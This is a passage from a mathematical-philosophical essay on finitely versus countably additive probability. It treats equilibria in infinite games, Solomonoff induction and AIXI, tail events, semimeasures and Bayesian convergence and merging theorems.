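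For finitely many players, the proof starts by limiting each player to a finite set of options, which gives a game that has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. The finite sets then grow so that each option is included from some stage on. Because the set of finitely additive probabilities is compact, the equilibria converge along some selection of the stages, meaning that the expected value of every bounded payoff converges. Once an option is available, no player gains by switching to it in the finite games, so no player gains by switching to it in the limit. The players' choices also remain independent, because the limit of a product is the product of the limits.

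The theory works well in a location game. Customers live evenly spread along a road from 0 to 1 and go to the nearer of two shops. Player 1 must build at 0.8 or below, and player 2 at 0.8 or above. Player 2 does best at 0.8. Player 1 then gets 79.5% of the customers at 0.79 and 79.95% at 0.799, but only 50% at 0.8, where the shops are side by side. Player 1 therefore has no best location, and the game has no countably additive equilibrium. In the finitely additive equilibrium, player 1 is certain to build below 0.8 but has probability 0 of building below 0.8 − ε, for every positive ε. It gets 80% of the customers, which is the limit of its share as its location approaches 0.8 from below.

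The larger-number game has a less reassuring equilibrium, in which player 1 expects −1 and player 2 expects 1. Player 1 can't improve on this by naming a particular number, but switching to a new draw from the fair lottery could bring it anything up to 1, depending on the joint probability. Such switches don't need checking in a finite game, because a mixed strategy can't do better than the best option it uses. Khan and colleagues answer that a switch to a finitely additive strategy has no definite payoff until one specifies the finite strategies that converge to it.

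### Limits of finite games

For this reason they give special attention to equilibria that are limits of equilibria in finite games. Suppose player 1 can name numbers up to M and player 2 numbers up to N. If M is larger than N, player 1 wins by naming M. If M and N are equal, both players name that number and tie. Player 1's payoff in the limit can therefore only be 1, 0 or −1. The strategies that lead to the tie don't become the fair lottery in the limit, because each player always names its largest number, so every set of numbers has probability 0 or 1 at each stage and in the limit.

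Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a harder example in 1957. Two players each divide one unit of force between two battlefields, and player 2 has an extra half unit that must stay on the second battlefield. The larger force wins each battlefield. A player gets 1 for each battlefield won and −1 for each one lost, and player 2 pays player 1 a further 1. It can help to send just under half a unit to the first battlefield, so the result depends on who gets closer to one half without reaching it.

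| Who can get closer to 1/2 in the finite games | Player 1's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Player 2 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 2/5 |
| Player 1 | 3/7 |

Khan and colleagues calculate the first two values, and the same method gives the third. In a finite game whose payoffs add up to 0, all equilibria have the same expected payoffs. Khan and colleagues accept that this isn't true of the infinite game, and conclude that an infinite game isn't fully specified without saying which large finite games it represents. This view is consistent, but it means the rules of the infinite game don't determine what the players should expect.

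Finite approximations can also miss equilibria. Flesch, Kops and colleagues (2025), in *A general definition of perfect equilibrium*, cite a game with a Nash equilibrium that uses every part of the range of options but is not a limit of solutions to any finite approximations.

### Whitmeyer's counterexample

An option is strictly dominated if another option, or a random choice among finitely many others, does better whatever the other players do. It is weakly dominated if the alternative is never worse and sometimes better. In the larger-number game, naming n + 1 is never worse than naming n, and it is better if the opponent names n or n + 1, so every number is weakly dominated. Limits of finite equilibria give each number probability 0, but like every strategy, they give the set of all numbers probability 1. Khan and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that some of these limits give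 probability 0 to the whole set of options that a player would discard by repeatedly deleting weakly dominated ones.

*TANSTAAFE* (Whitmeyer 2026, short for "There Ain't No Such Thing as a Free Equilibrium") proves that no other definition of equilibrium can do better, even if the only requirement is that it exclude strictly dominated options. The proof adds numbered options to matching pennies. Option n is worth rₙ = n/(2(n + 1)) to the player who chooses it, so r₁ = 1/4, r₂ = 1/3 and r₃ = 3/8, and the values approach 1/2 without reaching it. The table gives player 1's payoffs, and player 2's are the negatives of these.

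| Player 1's choice | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails | Player 2: number m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | −1 | −rₘ |
| Tails | −1 | 1 | −rₘ |
| Number n | rₙ | rₙ | rₙ − rₘ |

Every number is strictly dominated, because the next number gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Heads and tails are not dominated, since each can give the highest payoff in the game. If the players ignore all the dominated options, only matching pennies is left. But against an opponent who chooses only heads or tails, number 1 guarantees a payoff of 1/4. Both players would want to switch to it, and their payoffs can't both be positive.

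Whitmeyer proves that no rule for assigning solutions to games can give every bounded game a solution, ignore the whole set of strictly dominated options and meet a minimal equilibrium condition. The condition applies to two-player zero-sum games. It requires that the payoff one player expects from switching alone, plus the payoff the other expects from switching alone, is at most 0. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, because neither player can expect more from switching than from staying, and the payoffs they expect from staying add up to 0. The proof works for any way of valuing uncertain payoffs that gives a sure gain a positive value, so strategies don't have to be probabilities.

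Players can give each dominated option probability 0 individually. If the numbers stop at k, both players choose k, because a smaller number pays less and heads or tails pays −rₖ. As k grows, the probability of any given number eventually stays at 0, while the total probability of the numbers stays at 1. Whitmeyer proves that every bounded game with finitely many players has a finitely additive equilibrium in which each strictly dominated option has probability 0.

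The location game has the same conflict. Every location below 0.8 is strictly dominated by one closer to 0.8, so player 1's equilibrium strategy uses only dominated locations. If player 1 ruled them out, both shops would be at 0.8, and player 1 could raise its share from 50% to 75% by moving to 0.7.

### Agents that reason about one another

A mixed strategy can represent either the other players' beliefs about an agent or the agent's own random choice. If it represents beliefs, Whitmeyer's theorem is awkward for models of ideal agents, which usually assume that each agent avoids strictly dominated options and expects the others to do the same. In the equilibrium of Whitmeyer's game, each agent is certain that the other will choose a number, but is also certain, for each number, that the other won't choose it. Howson's rule about countable lists of certainties forbids this combination. Agents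 that follow the rule and exclude each dominated number must exclude them all, and then the game has no equilibrium. Finite additivity guarantees an equilibrium only by letting all the probability fall on options that are each dominated.

If the strategy is a real random choice, the agent must commit to accepting whatever number it draws, even though it can see that the next number would certainly give a higher payoff. This agent strictly prefers an alternative to whatever it is about to do, whereas Savage's agent could be indifferent between an act and a strictly better one. The agent also can't produce such a draw by tossing ordinary coins, because some numbers would then have a positive probability.

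These problems matter less when countably additive strategies come close to an equilibrium. In Whitmeyer's game, if both players choose number 49, each expects 0, and no switch can gain as much as 0.01. Khan and colleagues prove that finitely additive limits of such approximate equilibria are exact equilibria, so these limits conveniently summarize strategies that agents can follow. They can even be a better guide than an exact countably additive equilibrium. In one of Khan and colleagues' games, two players always receive the same payoff, and the only countably additive equilibrium gives them 4 each. A finitely additive equilibrium in which both choose numbers just under 1 gives them 6 each. Countably additive agents that both choose 0.99 get about 5.94 each, and neither could gain more than 0.03 by switching.

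The larger-number game and the Sion–Wolfe game have no approximate equilibria of this kind. Two agents could know each other's strategies exactly, reason without mistakes and still both expect to win the larger-number game, because their strategies do not determine the joint probability. A designer could settle who wins by limiting how large a number each agent can write in the time available, but the game would then be finite, and Nash's theorem would already guarantee an equilibrium.

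## Predicting an endless stream of observations

The players in the larger-number game choose among infinitely many options at once. An agent that reads a stream of observations one at a time usually has an easier task, because each observation has only finitely many possible values, and infinity comes in only because the stream never ends. In that case, countable and finite additivity put the same constraints on the agent's beliefs about what it could observe by any given time. They differ only for beliefs about what happens "eventually" or "infinitely often".

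### Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI

Consider a stream of zeros and ones. A hypothesis ν gives each finite history x a probability ν(x) of being the start of the stream. After x, it therefore predicts that the next observation is 1 with probability ν(x1)/ν(x), where x1 is the history x followed by a 1. An agent that doesn't know which hypothesis is true can mix them, using prior weights that add up to 1:

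ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

The mixture ξ predicts by averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses, and a hypothesis loses influence when it predicts badly.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture of all the hypotheses that a computer program can express. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) weights each hypothesis in proportion to 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the hypothesis's shortest program. A hypothesis that needs 20 bits has a weight of roughly one in a million. The weights add up to 1, so this belief about which hypothesis is true is countably additive by construction, which rules out a fair lottery over the hypotheses.

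AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a model of an ideal agent that acts as well as predicts. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that determine how the percepts depend on its actions, and it weights them as Solomonoff did. It follows the policy (a rule for choosing an action after every possible history) with the highest expected total reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) assumes that the sets of actions and percepts are finite. Under that assumption, for any fixed policy, AIXI's weighted mixture of hypotheses is a belief about a stream with finitely many possible entries at each step, so results about prediction also apply to AIXI.

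### Why cylinder events cause no dispute

A cylinder event is one whose occurrence depends only on the first n observations, for some fixed n, such as "the third observation is 1" or "at least 40 of the first 100 observations are zeros". Given the agent's predictions, finite additivity is enough to determine the probability of every cylinder event. If each observation has finitely many possible values, these probabilities are automatically countably additive.

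We can prove this using continuity. Let B₁ ⊇ B₂ ⊇ B₃ ⊇ … be cylinder events such that no stream belongs to all of them. We need to show that P(Bₙ) goes to 0. It does, because Bₙ is empty from some n on. Suppose instead that none of them is empty, and pick a stream sₙ from each Bₙ. Since the first observation has only finitely many possible values, infinitely many of the chosen streams agree on it. Infinitely many of those also agree on the second observation, and so on. These shared observations form a stream s, and for every k, infinitely many of the chosen streams match s for the first k steps.

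Take any event Bₘ in the list, and suppose the first k observations determine whether it occurs. Some chosen stream sₙ with n ≥ m matches s for k steps. Since sₙ belongs to Bₙ, it also belongs to Bₘ, and so does s. Therefore s belongs to every event in the list, which contradicts the assumption that no stream does.

This proof relies on a property called compactness. *Homogeneous probability measures on the Cantor set* (2018) draws the same conclusion in terms of unions, that if infinitely many mutually exclusive cylinder events have a union that is also a cylinder event, all but finitely many of them are empty. Any finitely additive probability on the cylinder events is therefore already countably additive on them. A standard theorem then extends it to exactly one countably additive probability on the σ-algebra that the cylinder events generate.

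The proof fails if a single observation can take infinitely many values. For example, if the first observation can be any positive integer, then "the first observation is above n" is a cylinder event for every n. An agent that treats the observation as a fair lottery violates continuity on these events.

The endless number of steps still causes no trouble of its own. If the agent's beliefs about each single observation are countably additive, so are its beliefs about all cylinder events. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose the events in a shrinking sequence of cylinder events all have probability at least δ > 0. For each step j, we can choose a finite set of values so that the probability of the observation falling outside it is less than δ/2ʲ⁺¹. These probabilities add up to less than δ/2, so each event still contains streams whose observations all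 stay within the chosen sets. Applying the compactness proof to those streams gives one that belongs to every event.

### What predictions leave open

"Zeros from some point on" is a tail event. No finite history proves or refutes it, because endless zeros could follow any history, and so could something else. (Many authors use the term more narrowly, for events that finitely many observations cannot affect. *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (2022) requires this of a game's payoffs. "Zeros from some point on" is a tail event in both senses.)

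An agent that always predicts the next observation as if it were a fair coin toss must give probability 0 to "zeros from step n on", for every n, because k zeros in a row from step n have probability 1/2ᵏ, however large k is. Under countable additivity, the probability of "zeros from some point on" is at most the sum of these zero probabilities, so it is also 0. If the agent's beliefs are only finitely additive, that probability can be 1. This happens with de Finetti's coin, counting tails as zeros, because every sequence the coin can produce ends in unbroken tails.

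Berti, Regazzini and Rigo give the general rule in *Modes of Convergence in the Coherent Framework*. If an agent has beliefs only about cylinder events, coherence lets it give a further event H any probability that is at least that of every cylinder event that guarantees H and at most that of every cylinder event that H guarantees. The only cylinder event that guarantees the event "zeros from some point on" is the impossible one, and the only cylinder event it guarantees is the certain one. The agent can therefore give "zeros from some point on" any probability from 0 to 1, whatever it predicts at finite times.

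Berti and colleagues use the same freedom to answer a question that de Finetti asked in 1930. For a random continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, the average of its values at n equally spaced points approaches the area under its graph as n grows. The question is whether the area must have distribution F if the probability distributions of these averages approach F. It must under countable additivity, but under finite additivity the area can have any distribution, and can even be independent of the function's values at any finite set of points.

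All this freedom comes from events like "a 1 will come", which the agent could observe to be true but could never observe to be false. Mathematicians call such events open. If an open event happens, there is a first step at which the observations prove it, so countable additivity requires its probability to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the observations prove it by step n.

*Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) proves that if a finitely additive belief agrees with a countably additive one on every open event, it agrees with it on the whole σ-algebra. This is because every event B in the σ-algebra lies between a closed event (the complement of an open one) and an open event whose countably additive probabilities are as close together as one likes. The finitely additive belief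 gives these two events the same probabilities, so its probability for B must lie between them too. So when each observation has finitely many possible values, the dispute is only about whether the probability that the agent will *ever* observe something can exceed the limit of the probabilities that it will have done so by step n.

Lester Dubins and Savage worked with finitely additive beliefs but used the agent's step-by-step predictions to fix the probabilities of open events, even for infinite sets of possible observations. In *Some Finitely Additive Probability* (1976), Purves and Sudderth extended these probabilities to the other events by a similar squeeze. If the predictions themselves are countably additive, this construction gives the usual countably additive probability. It is a natural default for a designer who specifies only an agent's predictions, but Berti and colleagues point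 out that de Finetti's coherence doesn't require it.

### Preferences about the whole history

Whether an agent's beliefs about tail events affect what it does depends on its utility function. A utility function on endless histories is continuous if the distant future can make only a small difference: for every positive ε, there is an n such that any two histories that agree for the first n steps differ in utility by at most ε. Discounted reward is continuous. For example, if each reward is between 0 and 1 and the reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ, the rewards after step n add at most 1/2ⁿ to the total.

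A continuous utility has the same expected value under any two beliefs that agree on cylinder events, even if only one of them is countably additive. For each history, let uₙ be the lowest utility of any history with the same first n steps. There are only finitely many possible beginnings of length n, so uₙ takes finitely many values and both beliefs give it the same expected value. With the discounted rewards above, the utility exceeds uₙ by at most 1/2ⁿ, so the two expected utilities differ by at most 1/2ⁿ. This holds for every n, so they are equal. An agent like AIXI that maximises discounted reward would therefore rank all its policies the same way under either belief.

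Two beliefs that give the same predictions at every step can still lead an agent that cares about the long run to make different choices. Suppose the agent's utility is the long-run fraction of heads in the stream, and someone offers it a sure utility of 1/4 instead. If it believes in an ordinary fair coin, it expects 1/2 and refuses, but if it believes in de Finetti's coin, it expects 0 and accepts.

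For some utilities that are not continuous, no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter show that continuity guarantees an optimal policy and warn that there is often no optimal policy for bringing about a tail event. In their example, the agent gets a reward only the first time it takes a certain action, say pressing a button. Pressing it first at step t earns 1 − 1/t, with no discounting. The agent gets 0.9 if it waits until step 10, 0.99 if it waits until step 100, and nothing if it never presses. Whichever step it plans to press at, it would earn more by pressing one step later.

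With finite additivity, the agent could draw the pressing time from the infinite fair lottery. For every m, the time is above m with probability 1, so the expected reward is at least 1 − 1/m. The expected reward is therefore 1, which no policy can beat. But the probability of pressing at any given step is 0, so if the agent carries out the policy by randomising afresh at each step, it behaves exactly like an agent that never presses, and gets nothing.

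### The finite-time error bound

The main guarantee for predictors like Solomonoff's is a limit on their total error. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff published the first such limit 14 years after his original paper. Suppose the true hypothesis μ has weight w in the mixture ξ. At each step, let p be the true probability that the next observation is 1 and q the predictor's probability for it. The sum of the expected squared errors (p − q)² over all steps is at most ½ ln(1/w).

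The proof uses the inequality ξ(x) ≥ wμ(x), which holds for every finite history x because wμ(x) is one of the terms in ξ(x) and no term is negative. The logarithm of μ(x)/ξ(x) is therefore at most ln(1/w), and so is its expected value under μ over all histories of length n. This expected value is called the relative entropy, written Dₙ.

The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its successive observations. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so Dₙ is the sum, over the first n steps, of the expected value of

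d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

d(p, q) is always at least 2(p − q)². Both are 0 when q = p. As q moves away from p, d(p, q) grows at the rate |q − p|/(q(1 − q)), while 2(p − q)² grows at the rate 4|q − p|. The first rate is at least as high because q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4. The total expected squared error over n steps is therefore at most Dₙ/2, which is at most ln(1/w)/2. Li and Teng add the squared errors for both possible observations, which are equal, so their bound is twice as large, ln(1/w).

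For a hypothesis with w = 2⁻²⁰, the limit is about 6.9. The expected number of steps on which the predictor is off by 0.1 or more is therefore at most 693, however long the stream. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a related limit for streams that involve no chance, where the probabilities that the predictor assigns to wrong observations add up to at most ln(1/w), or about 13.9 for the same w. A very short program can generate an endless stream of ones, so Solomonoff's predictor learns that stream fast.

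This guarantee still holds under finite additivity, because its proof uses no event about the whole stream. The total expected error for the first n steps depends only on the 2ⁿ histories of length n, and the bound on it is the same for every n. But the guarantee covers only expected errors at particular steps. Finite additivity alone doesn't imply that the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one, which is a claim about a tail event.

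A predictor can even make no errors and still have badly wrong beliefs about the long run. In an example from *Merging and testing opinions* (2014), an agent gives weight 1/2 to a true hypothesis under which ones are certain to occur infinitely often. It gives the other 1/2 to a hypothesis under which the stream behaves the same way up to a time drawn from an infinite fair lottery and then consists only of zeros. At any finite time, the lottery makes it certain that the change is still to come, so both hypotheses give the same correct predictions and the agent's total error is 0. But its probability that ones occur infinitely often stays at 1/2 whatever it observes, although the true probability is 1.

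The guarantee also depends on the true hypothesis being in the mixture. *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* argues that this is not a serious restriction if the mixture contains every computable hypothesis. But a real predictor can only approximate such a mixture, and Li and Teng show that the guarantee is then much weaker for hypotheses with small weights. If the relative entropy between the exact mixture and the approximation is η bits, the limit on the error includes a term proportional to η/w, where w is the true hypothesis's weight, and no better limit is possible in general. With w = 2⁻²⁰ and η equal to a thousandth of a bit, their limit is about 586, compared with 6.9 for the exact mixture. The worst cases are predictors that go wrong after a history to which the mixture assigns a very low probability but the true hypothesis assigns probability 1. On average over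 hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities, the extra error is only proportional to η.

### A switch that never comes next

The limit ½ ln(1/w) is useful only if w is positive. Suppose a stream starts with ones and changes to zeros for good at step N, and the agent thinks N is the result of an infinite fair lottery. Then each hypothesis "the switch comes at step n" has weight 0, so the limit is infinite for all of them and gives no guarantee.

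For every n, the agent is certain that N is above n, so after any number of ones it gives probability 0 to the next observation being a zero. Yet it is also certain that a zero will come. For the open event "a zero will come", the probability that the observations prove it by step n is 0 for every n, while the probability that they ever prove it is 1. This gap of 1 is the largest possible violation of countable additivity.

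Khan and colleagues use a similar belief about a stream of zeros with a single 1 in it. They prove that this belief gives every cylinder event the same probability as the belief that the zeros never end. In the same way, no prediction about a fixed time can distinguish an agent that is sure the ones will stop from an agent that is sure they will go on forever.

If the switch comes, say at step 1000, the agent sees something to which it gave probability 0, so it can't calculate its new beliefs as ratios. With suitable conditional beliefs of the kind de Finetti and Dubins allowed, the agent can become certain at once that the zeros will continue, and its total squared error is then only 1. But its beliefs about cylinder events don't require this, and it might just as well expect the ones to return. The agent does worse if the stream keeps switching back and forth and it thinks each waiting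 time comes from a new fair lottery. Although it foresaw infinitely many switches, it predicts at every step that no switch will come next, so it is completely wrong at every switch and its total error grows without bound.

The agent will also bet at any odds against a switch at the next step. Suppose that before each step n, until the switch comes, a trader pays it 1/3ⁿ for a promise to pay 1 if the switch comes at that step. The agent regards each payment as pure profit. But the payments add up to less than 1/2, so it loses more than 1/2 when the switch comes. This is the ticket book with bonuses, spread out over time, except that the agent makes only finitely many bets in any stream that has a switch. De Finetti's followers can still reply that the loss isn't certain, because the agent profits if the ones never end, which is possible even though the agent gives it probability 0.

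An agent could give "the switch comes at step n" the weight 1/(n(n + 1)). These weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1, so this belief is countably additive. If the agent instead gives half its belief to these weights and half to the fair lottery, its belief is merely finitely additive but still keeps the guarantee.

| Belief about the switch | Limit on total expected squared error if it comes at step 1000 | Probability that it comes at step 1000, after 999 ones |
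|---|---|---|
| Weights 1/(n(n + 1)) | 6.9 | 1/1001 |
| Half these weights, half fair lottery | 7.3 | 1/1001² |
| Fair lottery | None | 0 |

All three agents are certain that a switch will come. Halving the weights adds only ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, to the error bound. So the bound requires only a positive weight for each hypothesis that might be true, not countable additivity. But the half-and-half agent behaves more like the lottery agent as the ones continue. After 999 ones, it gives the lottery a probability of 1000/1001 and a switch at the next step a probability of about one in a million. The guarantee depends on favouring early switches, to which de Finetti would object.

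### Lost probability

Some programs in Solomonoff's mixture produce a few observations and then run forever without producing another, and no algorithm can identify all of them. Their share of the probability isn't assigned to any next observation, so the probabilities of the possible next observations may add up to less than the probability of the history so far. A belief function with this property is called a semimeasure.

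In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the empty history has probability 1 and every history of length n ≥ 1 has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The streams that begin with 0 and those that begin with 1 each have probability 1/4, but all streams together have probability 1, which violates even finite additivity.

Allowing histories to end restores additivity. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure that gives the empty history probability 1 comes from exactly one countably additive probability on the set of all finite and infinite histories. The semimeasure's value for x is the probability that the full history begins with x. The amount lost at x is the probability that the full history is exactly x. In the example, the history ends before the first observation with probability 1/2, and otherwise it is an endless series of fair coin tosses.

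This works for the reason given in the compactness proof. We can add an "end" symbol to the possible observations and let it repeat forever once it appears. The lost probability becomes the probability that the next symbol is "end". There are still only finitely many symbols, so the probabilities of cylinder events are countably additive and extend in the usual way.

The theorem doesn't determine what the lost probability means. It may be the chance that the stream ends, which for an agent like AIXI would be the chance of death. Or it may represent ignorance, in which case the agent has a set of probability assignments, one for each way of dividing the lost probability among the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy by its lowest expected utility across this set, which they calculate with the Choquet integral. A third option, which Solomonoff used, is to rescale the probabilities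 of the next observations so that they add up to the probability of the history.

These readings can lead to different choices. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the agent chooses action 1, for a reward of 1, or action 2, for a reward of 2, at each step. Rewards at step t are weighted by 1/2ᵗ. Action 1 is safe, but each time the agent chooses action 2, half of the remaining probability is lost before the reward arrives. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the lost probability means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, because the agent also has only a 1/2ᵗ chance of surviving to receive the reward at step t.

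| Reading of the lost probability | Always 1 | Always 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, if a reward of 0 is possible | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, if every reward is 1 or 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 |

When rewards can't be negative and a reward of 0 is possible, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 from then on, which is as bad as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings then always give the same value. They also note that in the perilous environment, where no reward can be 0, the ignorance reading gives action 2 a higher value than 2/3. If the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, the lost probability contributes another 2/3, so the risky policy gets a higher value than the safe one.

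Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that lost probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops producing output has failed to predict, and it is hard to see why that should be evidence that the agent will die. Treating lost probability as a chance of death can also have alarming effects. Wyeth and Hutter cite a 2016 paper by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter, which found that an agent that does so will seek death if its rewards are all negative, because death ends the negative rewards. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

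Rescaling can affect what the agent learns. The error bound holds with or without it, because moving the lost probability to one of the possible observations can only reduce the relative entropy. But the bound assumes that some hypothesis in the mixture is true. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) discusses streams in which every even-numbered observation copies the one before it, while the odd-numbered ones follow no computable pattern. With rescaling, the predictor becomes reliably confident of the copies on every such stream, but without rescaling there are some on which it never does.

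With only finite additivity, the extension theorem would also no longer give a unique probability to the open event "the history will end." In the simple example, the history ends at the start with probability 1/2 and has probability 0 of ending at any particular later step. A merely finitely additive agent could assign these same probabilities and still be certain that the history will end, by spreading the remaining 1/2 evenly over the later steps, as in a fair lottery. With discounted rewards, this would not affect its choices. It would matter only to an agent with a discontinuous utility, such as one that values surviving forever.

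## Convergence to the truth with probability one

A Bayesian agent may start with almost any probabilities, so critics complain that its conclusions are only as good as those probabilities. Bayesians usually answer that evidence eventually makes up for a bad start. The error bound for Solomonoff's predictor supports this answer for predictions at particular steps. Two older theorems, which both assume countable additivity, cover every hypothesis about the stream, including those that no finite history settles.

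### The two theorems

Suppose an agent with countably additive beliefs P observes an endless stream of zeros and ones and conditionalises on what it sees. Let hₙ be the first n observations, and let H be any event in the σ-algebra generated by the cylinder events, such as "ones occur infinitely often". Then, with probability 1 under P, the agent's credence P(H | hₙ) tends to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false. This convergence theorem goes back to Paul Lévy in 1937 and Joseph Doob in 1953.

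David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the merging theorem in 1962. It concerns two agents with countably additive beliefs P and Q who see the same stream. If Q gives probability 0 to every event that P does, then, with probability 1 under Q, the largest gap between P(E | hₙ) and Q(E | hₙ) over all events E shrinks to 0. So if two agents agree on which events have probability 0, each is certain that their forecasts about everything will become nearly the same.

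For example, suppose two agents both think that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.5 or 0.6, but one gives 0.6 a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.9. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, their probabilities for 0.6 are 0.45 and 0.99. After 600 heads in 1000 tosses, both are above 0.9999999. If one agent had started certain of 0.5, it would have stayed certain, and the tosses would have moved the other agent's probabilities further from its own. Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, quotes a 1963 paper by Savage and two co-authors that calls such merging "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'".

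### Where countable additivity enters

Nielsen's proof of the convergence theorem begins by replacing H with a cylinder event C, which the agent can check. Let D be the event that exactly one of H and C happens. Under countable additivity, one can always choose C so that the probability of D is as small as one likes, say below 1/10,000. Finite additivity alone doesn't guarantee that such a C exists.

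Suppose the first k observations settle whether C happens. From then on, the agent's credence in H differs from the truth value of C (1 or 0) by at most P(D | hₙ), so the agent is close to the truth unless D happens or P(D | hₙ) becomes large. To bound the chance that P(D | hₙ) ever exceeds 1/100, consider the histories at which it first does so. These histories are mutually exclusive, and D has a conditional probability above 1/100 given each of them. Since the total probability of D is below 1/10,000, the probabilities of these histories add up to less than 1/100. There may be infinitely many of them, so we again need countable additivity to conclude that their union also has probability below 1/100.

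So with probability above 0.98, the agent's credence stays within 1/100 of the truth from step k on. The same argument works with smaller numbers, so for each of the margins 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on, the agent is certain that its credence will eventually stay within that margin. To be certain that its credence converges, it must be certain of all these claims together. The step from being certain of each claim to being certain of all of them together is Howson's rule about countable lists of certainties, which countable additivity implies.

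The merging theorem also depends on approximating events by cylinder events. *Merging and testing opinions* shows that forecasts about cylinder events merge even if both agents are merely finitely additive. When each observation has finitely many possible values, beliefs about these events are automatically countably additive, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies to them. To extend the result to another event E, one needs a cylinder event F that almost coincides with it. The gap between the forecasts for E is then at most the gap for F plus each agent's probability that exactly one of E and F happens. (For merely finitely additive agents, the two sets of beliefs also have to be compatible in a stricter sense: if the probabilities of a sequence of events shrink to 0 under P, they must do so under Q.)

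### An agent stuck at one half

Suppose an agent gives "all ones" a probability of 1/2 and believes that otherwise the first zero comes at a step drawn from an infinite fair lottery. Each particular step then has probability 0 of bringing the first zero, but "a zero at some time" has probability 1/2. For every n, the agent is certain in advance that the first n observations will be ones, so it learns nothing from seeing them:

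P(all ones | n ones) = P(all ones) / P(n ones) = (1/2) / 1 = 1/2.

After a trillion ones, the agent's credence in "all ones" is still 1/2. A zero would refute "all ones" at once, but if none ever comes, its credence stays at 1/2 forever. The agent therefore assigns probability 1/2 to never converging to the truth.

Countable additivity rules this out by continuity. As n grows, the events "the first n observations are ones" shrink to "all ones", so P(n ones) must fall to P(all ones). The agent's credence in "all ones" after n ones is P(all ones)/P(n ones), so it must rise to 1. Suppose the agent gives "all ones" a prior credence of 1/2 and spreads the remaining 1/2 over the possible times of the first zero in proportion to 1/(n(n + 1)). After n ones, its credence in "all ones" is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 9/10 after 8 ones and 99/100 after 98.

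The proof of the convergence theorem fails for the stuck agent because no cylinder event closely approximates "all ones". Any cylinder event has probability 1 if it includes the stream of ones and probability 0 if it doesn't. Either way, the probability that the cylinder event or "all ones" happens, but not both, is 1/2.

Merging fails too. The stuck agent's beliefs are an equal mixture of those of two other agents, one certain of "all ones" and the other certain that a zero will come at a step drawn from the fair lottery. All three make the same predictions about every fixed time. As long as the ones continue, the stuck agent's credence in "all ones" stays at 1/2, while the other two stay at 1 and 0. *Merging and testing opinions* proves more generally that when observations have finitely many possible values, an agent is sure to merge with every compatible agent exactly when its beliefs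 are not a mixture of two different sets of beliefs that agree on every cylinder event. Finite data support both parts of such a mixture equally, so they can never change the weights.

### Does countable additivity assume that counterexamples come early?

The countably additive agent in the example learns quickly because it is 99% sure that the first zero, if there is one, will come within 99 steps, so seeing 99 ones rules out most of the probability it gave to a zero ever appearing. Kevin Kelly argued in 1996 that every countably additive agent must make some assumption of this kind. As Bartha reports the objection, countable additivity requires us to think that a counterexample to a universal hypothesis, if one ever comes, is far more likely to come in some finite stretch of the future than in all the time after it. This is de Finetti's complaint about the lottery, applied to when the first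 counterexample will come. If Kelly is right, the convergence theorem cannot show that Bayesian learning is reliable, because it relies on an assumption about the timing of counterexamples that has not been argued for.

However, the required assumption can be very weak, because the finite stretch can be as long as one likes and "early" need not mean early by human standards. Suppose an agent gives "all ones" a probability of 1/2 and spreads the other 1/2 evenly over the first trillion steps. After a million ones, its credence in "all ones" has risen only to 0.50000025. The convergence theorem applies to this agent, but over those million steps it learns, in practice, as little as the agent with the fair lottery. The theorem puts no limit on how long an agent can take to learn anything, so both the assumption and the guarantee are weaker than they first appear.

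Bartha thinks we can identify and set apart the cases in which countable additivity is unreasonable, so that they don't threaten its use in the philosophy of science. This is plausible when the agent knows something about how exceptions arise. For instance, if each observation has the same small chance of being an exception, the first exception is more likely to come at any given observation than at the next. But an agent that has no idea when a law of nature might fail seems to be in the same position as someone holding a ticket in de Finetti's lottery.

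The stuck agent can also express David Hume's doubt about whether past regularity should make us confident about the future. Nielsen observes that merely finitely additive agents can take such doubts seriously. Countable additivity forbids this doubt, because a countably additive agent that gives "all ones" any positive probability is certain that the evidence will eventually convince it if "all ones" is true.

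### Belot's charge of immodesty

Other critics have objected to the phrase "with probability one". As Nielsen recounts, Clark Glymour in 1980 and John Earman in 1992 pointed out that the probability is the agent's own. The theorems prove that a Bayesian is certain it will reach the truth, not that it will. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot argued that this counts against Bayesianism, because a Bayesian has to be certain of success even about questions where failure is, in one mathematical sense, typical.

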